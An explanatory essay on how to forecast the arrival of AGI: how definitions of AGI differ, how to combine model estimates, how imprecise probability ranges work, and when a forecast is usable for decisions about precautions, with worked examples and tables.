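Intermediate milestones offer a partial test of AGI forecasters. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting events that will have clear answers sooner, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill at predicting some AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. These forecasts test a forecaster's view of progress up to the milestone, but not her guess about how much remains after it, which accounts for most of the disagreement about AGI.

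Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A confident AGI forecast could attract money and make AGI arrive sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true chance is 10% plus half of whatever probability forecasters publish. If they publish 10%, the chance becomes 15% and their forecast is wrong. If they publish 20%, the chance is 20% and their forecast is correct. An event whose chance depends on the forecast can therefore still have a correct probability, but finding it requires knowing how investors react.

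### An event without a clear boundary

A probability also needs an event that people can recognize. On Metaculus, over 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question judged this by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think the definition is too weak to have much relevance to the economy or public policy.

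Stricter definitions produce much later dates. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of an expert panel in April and May 2026. The survey's definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

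Not all of that gap comes from the definitions, because different people answered the questions. Wording a question about the same definition differently can also move the median answer by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

The definition of AGI used here requires software to do "virtually any" cognitive task, which could mean 95% of tasks or 99.9%. Suppose AI can do 80% of tasks today, and the share it can't do halves every eighteen months. It would reach 95% in three years, 99% in six and a half and 99.9% in eleven and a half. Two people could agree on everything about AI's progress and still disagree by more than eight years about when AGI arrives. If the last few tasks turn out to be much harder than the rest, the gap could be far longer.

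People already disagree about whether an existing system is AGI. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, some took it as the arrival of AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, disagreed, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, reported a score of 62.7% for Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. It said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. A probability that AGI will arrive by a given date assumes that it doesn't exist yet, so anyone who thinks Astra is AGI can't calculate one.

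If a forecaster gives 90% to an exam-based definition of AGI and 10% to a strict one, averaging them to 50% doesn't help, because the definitions describe different events and the average isn't the probability of either one. She should pick the definition that fits the decision. An agency worried about cyberattacks needs a definition based on what one system in a laboratory can do, whereas a pension fund needs one based on AI replacing a large share of paid work.

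### Averaging over models

Averaging makes more sense when several models forecast the same event. Suppose three models give AGI a 3%, 20% and 60% chance of arriving within ten years. The 3% is close to the result of counting each calendar year as a failed attempt, and the 60% is about what the earlier threshold example gave with spending frozen. The table shows two ways of combining the three forecasts.

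| Weights on the 3%, 20% and 60% models | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28% | 18% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 14% | 8% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 42% | 37% |

The simple average is correct if exactly one of the models is right and each model's weight is the probability that it is the right one. The geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives extreme forecasts more influence. If one model gives 0%, the result is 0% whatever the other forecasts are. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a forum post about combining such estimates, discuss which method should be the default, and one who favours the geometric mean accepts that the simple average has a reasonable case.

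The weights change the answer threefold, and a forecaster who waits to see whether AGI arrives can correct them only very slowly. Starting from equal weights, and assuming each model spreads its chance evenly over the years, one year without AGI lowers the average probability of AGI in the following ten years only from 28% to 27%. Ten years without it would lower the average to 20%. A forecaster can learn faster by checking each model's predictions of training costs or test scores, although a model can be right about those and wrong about AGI.

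All three models may also be wrong. If the forecaster keeps 20% of her weight for models nobody has thought of and splits the rest equally among the three, the average could be from 22% to 42%, depending on the probability those unknown models would give. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can supply the probability that it is itself mistaken, so this part of the forecast will always be a judgement.

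### Ranges, scenarios and robust decisions

Many people who accept degrees of belief think a single number is too precise. They prefer a range, sometimes called an imprecise probability, containing every probability the forecaster considers reasonable. The weights in the table would give her a range of 14% to 42%. When new evidence arrives, she updates each number in the range separately. Evidence that is three times as probable if AGI is coming as it is otherwise would change the range to 33% to 68%. Every number would rise, but the range would widen, so new evidence doesn't always narrow it.

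Two forecasters can both say 28%, one after studying a problem for years and the other after averaging three models that contradict each other. Reporting a range instead of an average preserves this difference. The two should probably act alike if they have to decide today, as Knight suggested, but if they can wait, the second has more to gain from waiting because her estimate is more likely to change.

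Scenario planning avoids assigning probabilities. Sarma and colleagues compare it to military planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues favour measures that would be worthwhile whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as building expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. Other measures make sense only if AGI arrives early or only if it arrives late, and they suggest naming in advance the evidence that would prompt a rethink, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself.

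Investors can use the same approach. A data centre that could serve ordinary customers at a profit is a fairly robust investment, whereas a loan that a laboratory can repay only if it builds AGI by 2030 is a bet on one scenario.

Planning with scenarios still requires judging probabilities. There are endless possible futures, and a planner who prepares for the "plausible" ones has already decided which are too unlikely to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that the fear of being unprepared can justify almost any amount of spending. At some point the planner has to compare the cost of a precaution with the chance of needing it.

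### When a forecast is usable

A forecast is usable for a decision if every probability in its range leads to the same choice. Checking this requires working out the decision first, as a contributor to a discussion on Marcus's newsletter recommends for estimates of AI catastrophe. If a precaution costs $2 million and would prevent a $100 million loss should AGI arrive within ten years, it pays on average if the probability of AGI by then is above 2%. If the precaution costs $30 million, the probability has to be above 30%. The table applies two ranges to decisions with different thresholds. The wider range runs from the lowest of the three models' probabilities to the highest.

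| Probability above which the precaution pays | Range of 14% to 42% | Range of 3% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Take it | Take it |
| 10% | Take it | Open |
| 30% | Open | Open |
| 50% | Don't take it | Open |
| 70% | Don't take it | Don't take it |

The forecaster can make the decision that depends on whether the probability is above 2%, because her whole range of 14% to 42% is above it. She could make it even if her range were 3% to 60%. However carefully she worked out her range, she can't use it to settle the decision with a 30% threshold, because the true figure could be on either side of 30%.

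In the open cases, she can still wait, look for evidence that would move one end of the range past 30%, or take part of the precaution. Suppose the $30 million measure can be scaled down, with protection falling in proportion. Buying all of it loses $16 million on average if the probability is 14%, and buying none forgoes $12 million on average if it is 42%. If she buys 43% of it, for about $13 million, she will be at most $6.9 million worse off on average than if she had made the better of those two choices. That maximum occurs at both ends of the range.

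#### Objections to ranges

Choosing the ends of a range takes as much judgement as choosing a single number. The limits of 14% and 42% came from particular weights, and someone who put 0.9 on the model with the lowest or highest estimate, and 0.05 on each of the others, would get 7% or 55%. A forecaster can narrow her range to look useful, or widen it to look careful until it is too wide to be informative. It helps if she says what would have to be true for each end to be right.

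A range of probabilities can also be too wide to learn from. If it contains every probability above 0% and below 100%, ordinary evidence can't narrow it, because however strong the evidence is, some starting probabilities are extreme enough to stay near 0% or 100% after updating. A forecaster who wants to learn from evidence therefore has to rule out some probabilities in advance.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), which two bets can illustrate. One costs $30 and pays $100 if AGI arrives within ten years, and the other costs $60 and pays $100 if it doesn't. With a range of 14% to 42%, the first is worth between $14 and $42 and the second between $58 and $86, so neither is clearly worth its price. Someone who turns down every unclear bet would refuse both, even though together they cost $90 and are certain to pay $100.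 Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them. A defender of ranges can reply that the person should judge the two bets together. That works if the person knows both will be offered, but a firm or government often has to make decisions one at a time.

#### Very large stakes and measures that might not work

The usability test can be too easy to pass. If the possible loss is large enough, the threshold falls to a tiny fraction of a percent, and almost any forecast will support the precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a very small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. When the threshold is that low, the decision depends on the assumed size of the loss, and a better AGI forecast would not change it.

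The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. The $2 million measure was worthwhile at probabilities above 2% only because it prevented the whole $100 million loss. If it prevented only a tenth of that loss, the threshold would rise to 20%, which lies inside the range of 14% to 42%, so the range would no longer settle the decision. For many decisions about AI, nobody has tested how well the proposed measures work, so studying them may help more than another attempt to narrow the date.
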